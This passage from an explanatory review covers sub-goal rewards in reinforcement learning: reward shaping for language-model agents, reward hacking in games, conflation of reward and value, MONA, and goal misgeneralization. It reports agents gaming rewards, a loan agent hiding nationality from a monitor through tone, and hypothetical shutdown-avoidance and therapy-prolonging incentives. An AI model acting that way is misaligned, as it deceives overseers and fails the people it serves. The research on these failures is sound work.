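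The stage rewards and penalties also apply only in groups where no attempt passes or at least 75% do. In the other groups, each step gets 1 or −1 depending on whether the attempt passes. Those groups contain a useful mixture of passes and failures, so there is less need for extra rewards and no reason to accept their risk.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalties by leaving them out of a short training run for a 9-billion-parameter model. Trained without them, the model solved 49.4% of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with the penalties. The agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It printed messages and reread the same files, which filled its working space without helping to solve the problem. With the penalties, this behaviour almost disappeared.

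This is direct evidence that agents exploit positive sub-goal rewards when a language model judges them. It is weaker evidence that the penalties solved the problem, because the researchers counted the same kinds of behaviour that the rules penalise. That count would miss any tricks the rules don't cover, though the higher success rate suggests that any such tricks did little damage.

### Crediting a chain by its weakest step

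HIPIF and Lean4AgenticRL use penalties to limit what the agent can gain, while TEV's prerequisite rule does so by withholding credit for a step until the steps before it are right. Suppose a task is a chain of three equally weighted parts: a sales table, the totals calculated from it, and a summary of the totals. One agent gets the sales table mostly wrong but copies the totals and the summary from an old report that is nearly right. Another agent completes the sales table but has not started on the rest.

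| Agent | Sales table | Totals | Summary | Plain average | Average with TEV's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the later parts | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Completes only the first part | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A plain average gives the higher score to the agent that copied. TEV's rule caps the scores for that agent's totals and summary at 0.2, the score of the sales table they depend on, so the agent that completed the first part scores higher.

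The rule also changes how much the agent's next improvement raises its reward. If the first agent raises the sales table from 0.2 to 0.5, the plain average rises by 0.1, but the average with TEV's rule rises by 0.3, because the table's low score was limiting the scores of all three parts. Polishing the summary would not raise the reward. The reward therefore encourages the agent to fix the earliest serious mistake, where a correction helps most.

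TEV still adds up the parts' scores after applying the rule, so an agent gets credit for finishing the early parts. Scoring the whole chain by its weakest part would be stricter, but it would bring back the original problem. Both agents' attempts would score little or nothing until they started the last part, and in many groups every attempt would score 0.

Hu and colleagues did not train an agent with a plain sum for comparison, so it is unclear how much the rule contributes to their results. Hard gates did worse than a plain weighted sum in the earlier experiments on rubrics, which is a reason for caution, but apparently this was because the judge made mistakes. Such mistakes should be rare in TEV, where a program compares the work with a known answer.

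MiRA scores progress by counting the sub-goals that the agent has reached, so an attempt that misses one of four gets 0.75. Its checker found at least one sub-goal missing in 40% of successful attempts. If MiRA instead scored an attempt by its weakest sub-goal, all of those attempts would get a progress score of 0, the same as an attempt that never left the first page.

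## How rewarding sub-goals can defeat the main goal

In the experiments with language models, a badly designed sub-goal reward mostly made attempts longer or lowered success rates. Such a reward can also make an agent abandon the main goal, and researchers have recorded cases of this since the 1990s.

### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained the cycling agent mentioned earlier. It rode in circles because part of every circle earned a reward and the rest carried no penalty. According to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In some later accounts, including the one by Marklund and colleagues, it circles the goal instead.

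OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. The sub-goal rewards were already part of the game, rather than added to speed up training. They do little harm when people play, because people want to finish anyway.

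OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on such feedback, without access to the game's score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict the reward from these choices. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

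In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the three games, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues say the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent should have jumped up to catch a suspect hiding in a window, but it walked left and right below him.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the reward for climbing the ladder to imprecise timing. If a clip shows the agent climbing and then scoring, for example, the reward model may give some of the credit to the climb. The reward probably doesn't reflect an annotator's judgment that the ladder leads to the key, because in most of these experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's real score.

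The human annotators rewarded the means to a goal, although the instructions told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

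Rewards for sub-goals are also common outside games. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and found that 13 used reward shaping, such as penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a reward for staying near the centre line with rewards for safety can make a car keep following slow vehicles.

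### How a small reward for the means can win

All these agents received reward for something that usually comes before success. Marklund and colleagues studied how large such a reward has to be before it does serious damage. They say that a proxy reward conflates reward and value to degree β (beta) if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here 0 < β ≤ 1, and at β = 1 the proxy is pure value. The scale and the constant don't affect which policy earns more.

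A delivery robot can illustrate the paper's three-state example. The robot waits for parcels. At each step, a parcel arrives with probability ε (epsilon), and the robot opens the door for it. The open door lets heat out, which gives a reward of −1 per step. The robot can then deliver the parcel for a reward of M and go back to waiting, or it can hold the door open for any number of steps.

Suppose M is 20, ε is 0.01, and the designer replaces the −1 for an open door with a reward of 1 to encourage the robot.

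| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door open | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Parcel delivered | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

This task never ends, so Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step. The value of a state is then how much more total reward the robot can expect from that state onward, including the state's own reward, than it would collect at the long-run average rate. The values in the table are relative to waiting. The open door has a high value because a delivery is one step away.

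A full round of waiting, opening the door and delivering takes 102 steps on average, since the robot waits about 100 steps for a parcel.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every parcel | (20 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.19 | (20 + 1)/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Hold the door open forever | −1 | 1 |

If the robot is trained on the proxy reward, it will hold the door open forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A delivery still earns twenty times as much as a step with the door open, but the robot can make a delivery only about once every hundred steps, while it can earn the door reward at every step.

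The proxy in this example has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and about 0.06 would have been enough to change the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their three states (Theorem 1). However small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1.

A large M makes things worse, even though it makes deliveries more attractive, because the value of the open door also grows with M and a fixed share of that value soon exceeds the cost of 1. When ε is close to 0, the degree of conflation needed is roughly 1/M, which is 5% for a delivery worth 20 and 0.1% for one worth 1,000.

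Marklund and colleagues also explain the result using a triangle with one state at each corner. Each policy is a point in the triangle, and the more time the robot spends in a state, the closer the point is to that corner. The robot that delivers every parcel spends 98% of its time waiting and 1% in each of the other two states. No policy is closer to the delivery corner, so the possible policies fill only a thin sliver along the edge between "waiting" and "door open".

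The rewards define a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the point of the sliver farthest in that direction. With the true rewards, that point is the sliver's low peak, where the robot delivers every parcel. But the sliver is so flat that tilting the direction slightly toward "door open" makes that corner the farthest point. A robot that switches from delivering to holding the door open spends 1 percentage point less of its time at deliveries, which loses it about 0.2 reward per step, and 99 points more with the door open. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the open door therefore makes holding it open the better policy. If parcels arrived more often, the sliver would be taller and the proxy could be less accurate without causing harm.

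A faulty reward that is harmless when an agent is short-sighted can also defeat the main goal when the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Suppose that the robot has just opened the door and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, holding the door open has a proxy return of 10 and delivering every parcel has a proxy return of about 20, so the robot delivers the parcels. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 41, so it holds the door open.

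### Conflation without a bonus

Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce a reward for the open door even if nobody adds one by hand. In this method, which Ibarz and colleagues also used, a program looks for the reward function that best explains which clips people preferred. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within the clips.

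Suppose a person compares two clips that start with the robot waiting. In one it opens the door, and in the other it keeps waiting. The person prefers the first clip because they know a delivery will soon follow once the door is open, even though the open door itself does some harm. The program doesn't account for this foresight, so it infers that open doors are rewarding.

Let s₁ and s₁′ be the states in which the two clips end, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The person chooses the first clip with probability

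σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

where V is the value the person attributes to a state. The program tries to match this with

σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data, it can match every choice only if differences in learned reward equal differences in value. The learned reward is then the value plus a constant (Theorem 2), provided that the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states together. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. More data would not help, because the error is in the assumption about how people choose.

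The robot would now earn 18.6 for every step with the door open, compared with an average of about 0.38 for delivering every parcel. In the three-state example, training on the learned reward leads to the worst policy for any ε if M exceeds a threshold (Theorem 3). For ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 1.01, so almost any delivery worth making would exceed it. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value rather than pure value, but that can cause the same failure.

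### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues expect rewarding sub-goals to cause trouble when the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can often visit some state that has a high value and a reward well below average. The boat race meets both conditions, because the boat can finish a race only once while the targets keep reappearing. TEV's agents took more turns when they earned reward for the level of their progress, which was a mild case of the same problem.

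In their next, hypothetical example, a company trains an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, using a reward learned from transcripts of professional therapy. Therapists usually expose patients to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing their hands, and ask them to resist the compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. The AI is likely to be rewarded for each short abstention. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI may maximize its reward by having patients repeat one-minute abstentions forever. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned company would notice and fix this, but they think the AI might then exploit another intermediate step.

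They also give a new reason why an AI system might avoid shutdown. The familiar argument is that staying on is a means to almost any end, since a robot that is off can't fetch the coffee. In their version, the person wants the agent to shut down. Steps toward shutdown therefore have a high value, and a proxy reward that conflates reward and value rewards them. The agent gets no more reward after it shuts down, so it gets more by repeating these steps without finishing. For example, it might get reward each time it saves its work and closes its programs, if it can reopen them.

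The theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general result to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example is designed to be fragile, and many tasks are not like it. In DoorKey, for instance, agents with hand-written sub-goal rewards reached the goal every time in the 8-by-8 room.

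### Correcting the reward during training

The simplest remedy is to keep checking what the agent does. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they kept training it alongside the agent, the annotator saw clips of the new trick in the comparisons and marked them down, which closed the loophole. The score sometimes dropped for a while before recovering.

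This method needs new human judgements throughout training. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, and the annotators labelled new clips about every six hours. The method also works only if the annotators can recognise the trick. They can easily spot an agent standing on a ladder, but they may miss a flaw in a long piece of software.

### Paying once, or paying for changes

A designer who knows which sub-goal is causing the trouble can set the reward function to reward it only once. In the delivery example, the robot would be rewarded for opening the door but not for holding it open, so it would have no reason to stay.

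*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes agents that earned early rewards as they neared a destination. These rewards rose from nothing at 200 metres from the goal to the full goal reward at 100 metres. To stop agents from circling the goal to collect them, the researchers rewarded each place only once, and only when the agent was getting closer. Even so, an agent could earn slightly more by taking a longer route, presumably because it passed more rewarded places.

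The rule also needs a record of the rewards the agent has already received. The reward model in the Atari experiments had only the last four frames as input, so it could not distinguish an agent that had just reached the top rung from one that had been there for an hour. In a task that never ends, the reward has to become available again with each new parcel, so the designer must make sure that the robot can't renew it itself, for example by carrying a delivered parcel back out.

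Potentials remove the gain from repetition without such a record. In the doorway example, if the open door has a potential, the robot gains it when it opens the door and loses it later in the round. Holding the door open adds nothing in an undiscounted task. The averages are again −1 for holding the door open and 0.19 for delivering, so the intended policy scores higher.

But the designer must already have a true reward to add the potential to. A reward model learned from people's choices outputs a single number that mixes reward and value, and the designer can't tell from that number how much of it belongs in the potential. Potentials that cancel over each attempt also can't distinguish between failed attempts, which was the problem with TEV.

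### Rewarding actions for how good they are

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about learning from choices. It also assumes that people take the future into account, but in its analysis the learned reward can depend on the action as well as the state. The program then learns the optimal advantage, which is how far an action falls short of the best action available. The best action scores 0 and every worse one scores below 0.

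When the door is open, delivering the parcel has an advantage of 0 and holding the door has an advantage of about −1.19. This differs from the previous result because the reward now depends on the action as well as the state, so the robot gets credit for opening the door but a separate, low score for holding it open. A reward that depends only on the state gives the credit whenever the door is open, so the robot can collect it repeatedly by holding the door.

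Knox and colleagues prove that the exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the same best policies as the true reward. The highest possible total reward is then 0, and the agent gets it only by always choosing a best action. Using the true values as a shaping potential gives the same rewards.

A learned advantage is only approximate, and an error that shifts every score by the same amount is especially harmful. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step on its way to a desk, without discounting. A step away from the desk has an advantage of −2, because it wastes that step and the step back. The step back has an advantage of 0, so each round trip totals −2. But the program can't learn the overall level of the scores by comparing clips of equal length, because adding a constant to every score changes both clips' totals equally. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, each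 round trip earns 1, and the robot can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the desk. If the scores are too low, a robot may end a task too soon.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 runs in all. They compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, whether the highest total reward from a loop was positive or negative correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that continue past the end of a task, where every further step earns 0, brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

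They recommend taking the highest-scoring action directly. A constant error in the scores then has no effect, and the agent needs no further reinforcement learning. However, an advantage depends on the environment in which people judged the actions. If somebody closes a corridor, the scores still favour the old route, whereas a reward for deliveries would remain correct and the agent could learn a new route from it. Finding the highest-scoring action is also hard when an action is a whole page of text.

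Developers of chat models have done something similar, apparently by accident. According to Knox and colleagues, the training of several well-known models treated each reply as a separate task and ignored the rest of the conversation. That would be a strange way to use a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation, but it makes sense if the program actually learned an advantage from people's choices.

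### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this short-sightedness deliberate. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions for the sake of all the rewards that follow. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

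MONA would solve the problem with the door. Suppose the faulty proxy gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends with the door open and 20 for a delivery. An agent that looks only one step ahead prefers the delivery, which has the larger reward. Even if the reward were pure value, the agent would prefer 19.8 to 18.6. Treating value as reward causes problems when the agent adds it up over many steps, which MONA's agent never does.

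Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simplified tests, giving both the same rewards. The first two used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. The third was a small grid world.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass | Lower measured reward, but better code |
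| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Rewritten applications that secretly conveyed the nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | A box in front of the camera, then two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

Writing good tests is a sub-goal of writing a good program. Here it had its own reward, which depended on whether the tests were valid and correct but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned that easy tests would bring a high reward at the second step. With MONA, the reward for the second step did not influence how the agent wrote the tests, so the agent had no reason to make them easy.

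In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, although her income barely exceeded her expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent stressed how little money she had to spare.

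MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision on a rewritten application, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and the secret signalling returned. This restriction is serious because many methods of rewarding single steps use outcomes. MiRA's progress scores, for example, come from a network trained on successful attempts.

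MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. An agent could also try to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from later rewards, so it does not protect against goals that an agent has acquired without being rewarded for them.

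The main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. The agent may also fail at the task if the overseer's judgement is poor. In the grid world, the agent had to look further ahead to do well when the approval was noisier, and looking too far ahead brought back the trick with the camera.

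For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to monitor those systems more closely, and meant MONA for later systems whose strategies people can't reliably judge. Agents have become far more capable since, so this advice is worth reconsidering. However, all three tests were much simpler than the work agents now do.

### Rewarding the written plan

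Many language-model agents write out their reasoning or sub-goals before they act. An honest, sensible plan is a means to good behaviour, so a designer may want to reward good plans or penalise plans that contain a forbidden shortcut. But an agent trained this way can learn to write plans that look honest and sensible without behaving well.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software in emails. A simple scanner would probably catch the software. If the developers then penalise the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may keep sending the software but learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it.

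The loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In one run, the penalty was accidentally reversed, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in its tone. The model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to hide information from a monitor, but not that the penalty caused the hiding.

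A designer could avoid the risk by leaving the written plan out of the reward, but this would make some of the systems described earlier perform worse. HIPIF, for instance, penalises written sub-goals that refer to objects that don't exist, and its agents succeeded less often without its penalties. This rule is probably less risky than a penalty for admitting to a shortcut, because the agent can satisfy it by naming a real object and has nothing to conceal. However, it still gives the agent a reason to write sub-goals that pass the check, whether or not the agent is pursuing them.

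## Agents and components that pursue a sub-goal for its own sake

The boat and the bicycle earned high rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted, and a better reward function would have removed the incentive. An agent can also learn to pursue a sub-goal that earns no reward. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel and nothing for keys, and that it trains in buildings where every key leads to a delivery. It may learn to go after keys. In a building full of spare keys, it could then spend its time collecting them.

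*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one it trained on. A robot that bumps into walls in a new building has a different problem, because it has lost its skills. Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, where the agent scores well on its training reward, as the circling boat did. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on that reward in the new environment. Correcting the reward function wouldn't help, because it may already be right.

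### How a means comes to look valuable

The agent's value estimates are a likely source of this behaviour. Once the delivery robot has learned that holding the key has a value of 0.81, it can fetch the key without working out again why the key is useful. But the number alone doesn't show that the key's value depends on a locked door and a waiting parcel.

Suppose the robot trains in buildings with more locked rooms than keys. Each room needs one parcel, and each key works once. If we ignore discounting and count only the deliveries that the robot's current keys make possible, a robot with k keys and d rooms still locked can make the smaller of k and d deliveries. In training, k is always the smaller, so a network that only counts keys makes no errors.

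| Building | Keys held | Rooms still locked | Estimate from counting keys | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| New | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| New | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose the robot in the new building has three keys and can either pick up a fourth or make a delivery. It estimates that picking up the key leads to a state worth 4, while the delivery earns 1 and leaves two keys, for a total of 3. It therefore keeps picking up keys until none are left to collect. The true value of either choice is 3, so picking up the extra key takes time and gains nothing.

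Further learning can correct such an estimate. In the earlier example, the key becomes worthless once the doorway is bricked up. If the robot corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error after each run, the estimate falls from 0.81 to 0.28 after ten runs and to 0.10 after twenty.

However, many agents stop learning when training ends, so the old estimate stays. An agent that keeps learning corrects the estimate only after acting on it, which is too late if the action was irreversible. It may also avoid the experiences that would correct it. If the robot has learned to rate rooms without keys as worthless, it will rarely enter one and discover that it could have delivered a parcel there.

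Constant correction also pulls the estimates toward the reward function's errors, along with the rest of it, so an agent with a faulty reward gets better at exploiting the fault. A designer can avoid some of this by stopping the learning early, but the agent then keeps its current estimates, which may be wrong in new situations.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues tested for this kind of failure with Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the trained agent, without further learning, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

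The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held, and spent the rest of the run trying to collect the pictures. So the agent usually opened the chests late rather than not at all. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't say how often it occurred. The agent's return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the mazes may also differ in how many chests an agent can open, so the gap doesn't measure how much return the agent lost by collecting extra keys.

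"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the agent learned to seek keys partly because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests. In training, collecting more keys also led to more opened chests, so a policy that gathered keys and sometimes visited a chest earned a high reward.

Value estimates may be only part of the explanation. The agents were trained with PPO, which uses one network, the policy, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values during training. Langosco and colleagues compared the two networks in another game, CoinRun, where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when they made the wall passable, the agent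 ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic rated the spot in front of the wall highest. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. If something similar happened with the keys, correcting the critic's estimates alone would not be enough.

An agent can also make its own sub-goal obsolete. In a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent earns 1 point for each apple, loses 1 whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth having. In runs of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on short runs then kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Once the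 monsters were gone, agents trained on longer runs picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

### Training on the exceptions

This suggests that including training situations where the sub-goal is useless could help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many such situations an agent needs. In their grid-world version of Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. A varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests, as did all the test levels. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels had spare keys. In a simpler game, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the training levels.

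Rare exceptions have little effect because training never finds the exact best policy. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have spare keys, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as good enough if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

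One proposal is to choose the training levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets there. Suppose the delivery robot could make three deliveries in a building with ten keys, but makes only one because it spends too much time collecting keys. Its regret is 2. In a building with three keys and ten rooms, it makes all three possible deliveries, so its regret is 0. A program that selects levels with high regret will keep sending the robot to the first building until the robot stops collecting useless keys. If training brings the worst-case regret close to its minimum, the agent provably can't lose much return by pursuing the wrong goal in any possible level.

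The difficulty is that calculating regret requires the best possible return. When a solver calculated that return exactly, the most flexible of the regret-based methods worked even if only one training level in 100,000 had spare keys. When the method instead used the agent's best return so far in the level, it did worse than standard training in the keys game, where there were so few chests to open that the agent rarely got a high return by luck. In the delivery example, if the robot has never made more than one delivery in the building with ten keys, the estimated regret is 0, which gives the program no reason to send it there again.

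The method also needs a way to generate the unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them. Adding keys to a robot's simulated building is easy, but it is harder to list in advance every way a software agent's sub-goal, such as getting the tests to pass, could stop serving its purpose.

### Language models and useless keys

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that results like these carry over to language models. He argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and that many of the known examples depend on very simple agents. He writes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, its answer called this strategy inefficient because the game gives points for chests.

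A model that can explain the mistake may still make it when acting. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, a text map of a whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so the model needed the key. Others had a key but no door. A third set had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

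| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

The model handled the necessary sub-goal perfectly, but it still tended to go for the key when the key was useless. When there was no door, 75% of the few wrong moves it made were toward the key. When there were two routes, it picked up the key about two thirds of the time. Its success rate was lower with a key on the route, but this could be chance, since there were only about 100 pairs of runs.

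Arghal and colleagues had not trained the model on this task, so their experiment does not show that rewards for opening doors led it to value keys. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games during its earlier training, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always override this association. The result is some evidence against the idea that understanding a task is enough to prevent such behaviour. It does little to weaken Thorstad's main claim that no known case comes close to the kind of misgeneralization that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. A detour to a useless key adds a few moves, and in the grids without a door the model still almost always reached the goal. It failed more often in the grids with two routes, but it also failed about a quarter of the time there when there was no key. The much stronger models now available may do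 better.

### A component with a goal of its own

In an agent with several components, one of them can have a goal that the others lack. Suppose the planner tells the delivery robot's key-fetching component to get the key, and the component switches on a radio before it does so. Two different programs could produce this behaviour:

- The component's only goal is to have the key. It has a false belief that switching on the radio will bring this about, perhaps because the vibrations once shook the key off its hook. It tries the radio, sees that it still has no key, and then fetches it in the usual way.
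- The component has two goals, to have the key and to have music playing. It uses the radio for the music and its gripper for the key, and both actions work as intended.

The two robots look the same from the corridor until the component learns that the radio has no effect on the key. A component that had the false belief then stops using the radio, while one with the extra goal continues, because it never used the radio as a means of getting the key. A designer could therefore correct the belief and watch what happens, or read the program if it is readable. In a trained neural network, the goals aren't written down anywhere, so the behaviour may be the only evidence.

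In the second case, the goal of the whole robot is less clear. One could describe it as a delivery robot with a faulty part, or as a robot with two goals, delivering parcels and playing music. If another component reviews the robot's performance and removes whatever slows down deliveries, including the radio goal, that is a good reason to call delivery the goal of the whole system. But in some systems, the parts keep separate goals. For example, a company's staff have interests besides profit, and its legal and personnel departments protect some of those interests even when that lowers profit.

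Training could produce a component with a goal that nobody specified, in the same way as it produced the key collector. If a worker learned to fetch keys in buildings where more keys were always better, the command "have a key" might make it search for all of them. This differs from the worker that left a room by the nearest exit, which did exactly what its pseudo-reward specified.

A good stopping condition limits the damage. If a checking program returns control to the planner as soon as the robot has one key, the worker cannot look for a second. The planner could still repeatedly send the worker for more keys if its own value estimates favour them, so the designer has to test the planner too. A stopping condition also does not control how the worker gets the first key.

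### Levels that plan with simplified models

Every level of a hierarchical planner works with a simplified picture of the world, and the simplification affects how far that level can pursue a mistaken goal. The delivery robot's top level might represent only four situations: no key, key, door open and parcel delivered. The level below, which gets "fetch the key" as its goal, uses a more detailed picture with squares, walls and cupboards. People seem to plan in a similar way, since someone can decide to buy groceries without first working out which muscles to use.

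Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. It applies most strongly to a planner that searches every possible future for the one with the best score, since an extreme score often comes from an error in the measure. One argument for hierarchical planning is that it restricts this search. Suppose an AI has the broad goal of doing good, but its top level can choose only among familiar causes, such as curing malaria, and the next level only among familiar ways of working on malaria. The AI never considers a bizarre plan that scores well on some formula for "good", because no level has that plan as an option.

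This protection depends on the quality of the options. Options learned from people include a lot of common sense that nobody had to write into a reward function. For example, a system with such options would "get some groceries" by going to the shop, not by taking food from a neighbour's kitchen. But a system limited to such plans may miss better ones, and training it to find more effective options weakens the protection.

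The simplification also creates a danger at the boundary between levels. Suppose the level below can get a key from a cupboard ten steps away or take the porter's key from a desk four steps away. Its goal is "have the key", with a penalty for each step, so it takes the porter's. The porter is then locked out of every other room. The top level can't represent this, because its model doesn't distinguish between the two keys. It records a quick success and becomes more likely to use the same action next time. No level has made an error by its own measure, because none of their models includes the effect on the porter.

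While a level is working on a sub-goal, that sub-goal is its entire goal. The fixed costs in LeCun's architecture are one way to add what that goal leaves out, but they only cover harms that the designer thought of.

### The case for instrumental goals

Some researchers argue that instrumental goals are safer than terminal ones because they come with constraints that nobody has to list. For example, an agent that wants a key only in order to deliver a parcel has a reason not to drain the battery, drop the parcel or break the lock on the way, since each would make the delivery harder. If it wanted the key as an end in itself, it would have no reason to avoid any of these.

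If several robots share the work, more constraints apply. A robot that borrows a key should put it back where the others expect it, or tell them where it is. It should leave the charging point free when it doesn't need it. Batteries, keys and clear corridors are useful for nearly every delivery, so a robot that is only one part of the larger plan has a reason to keep them available to the others. On this argument, the usefulness of resources for almost any goal should make an AI with instrumental goals leave them for others on the same plan. That usefulness is also the basis of the familiar worry that an AI will seize resources.

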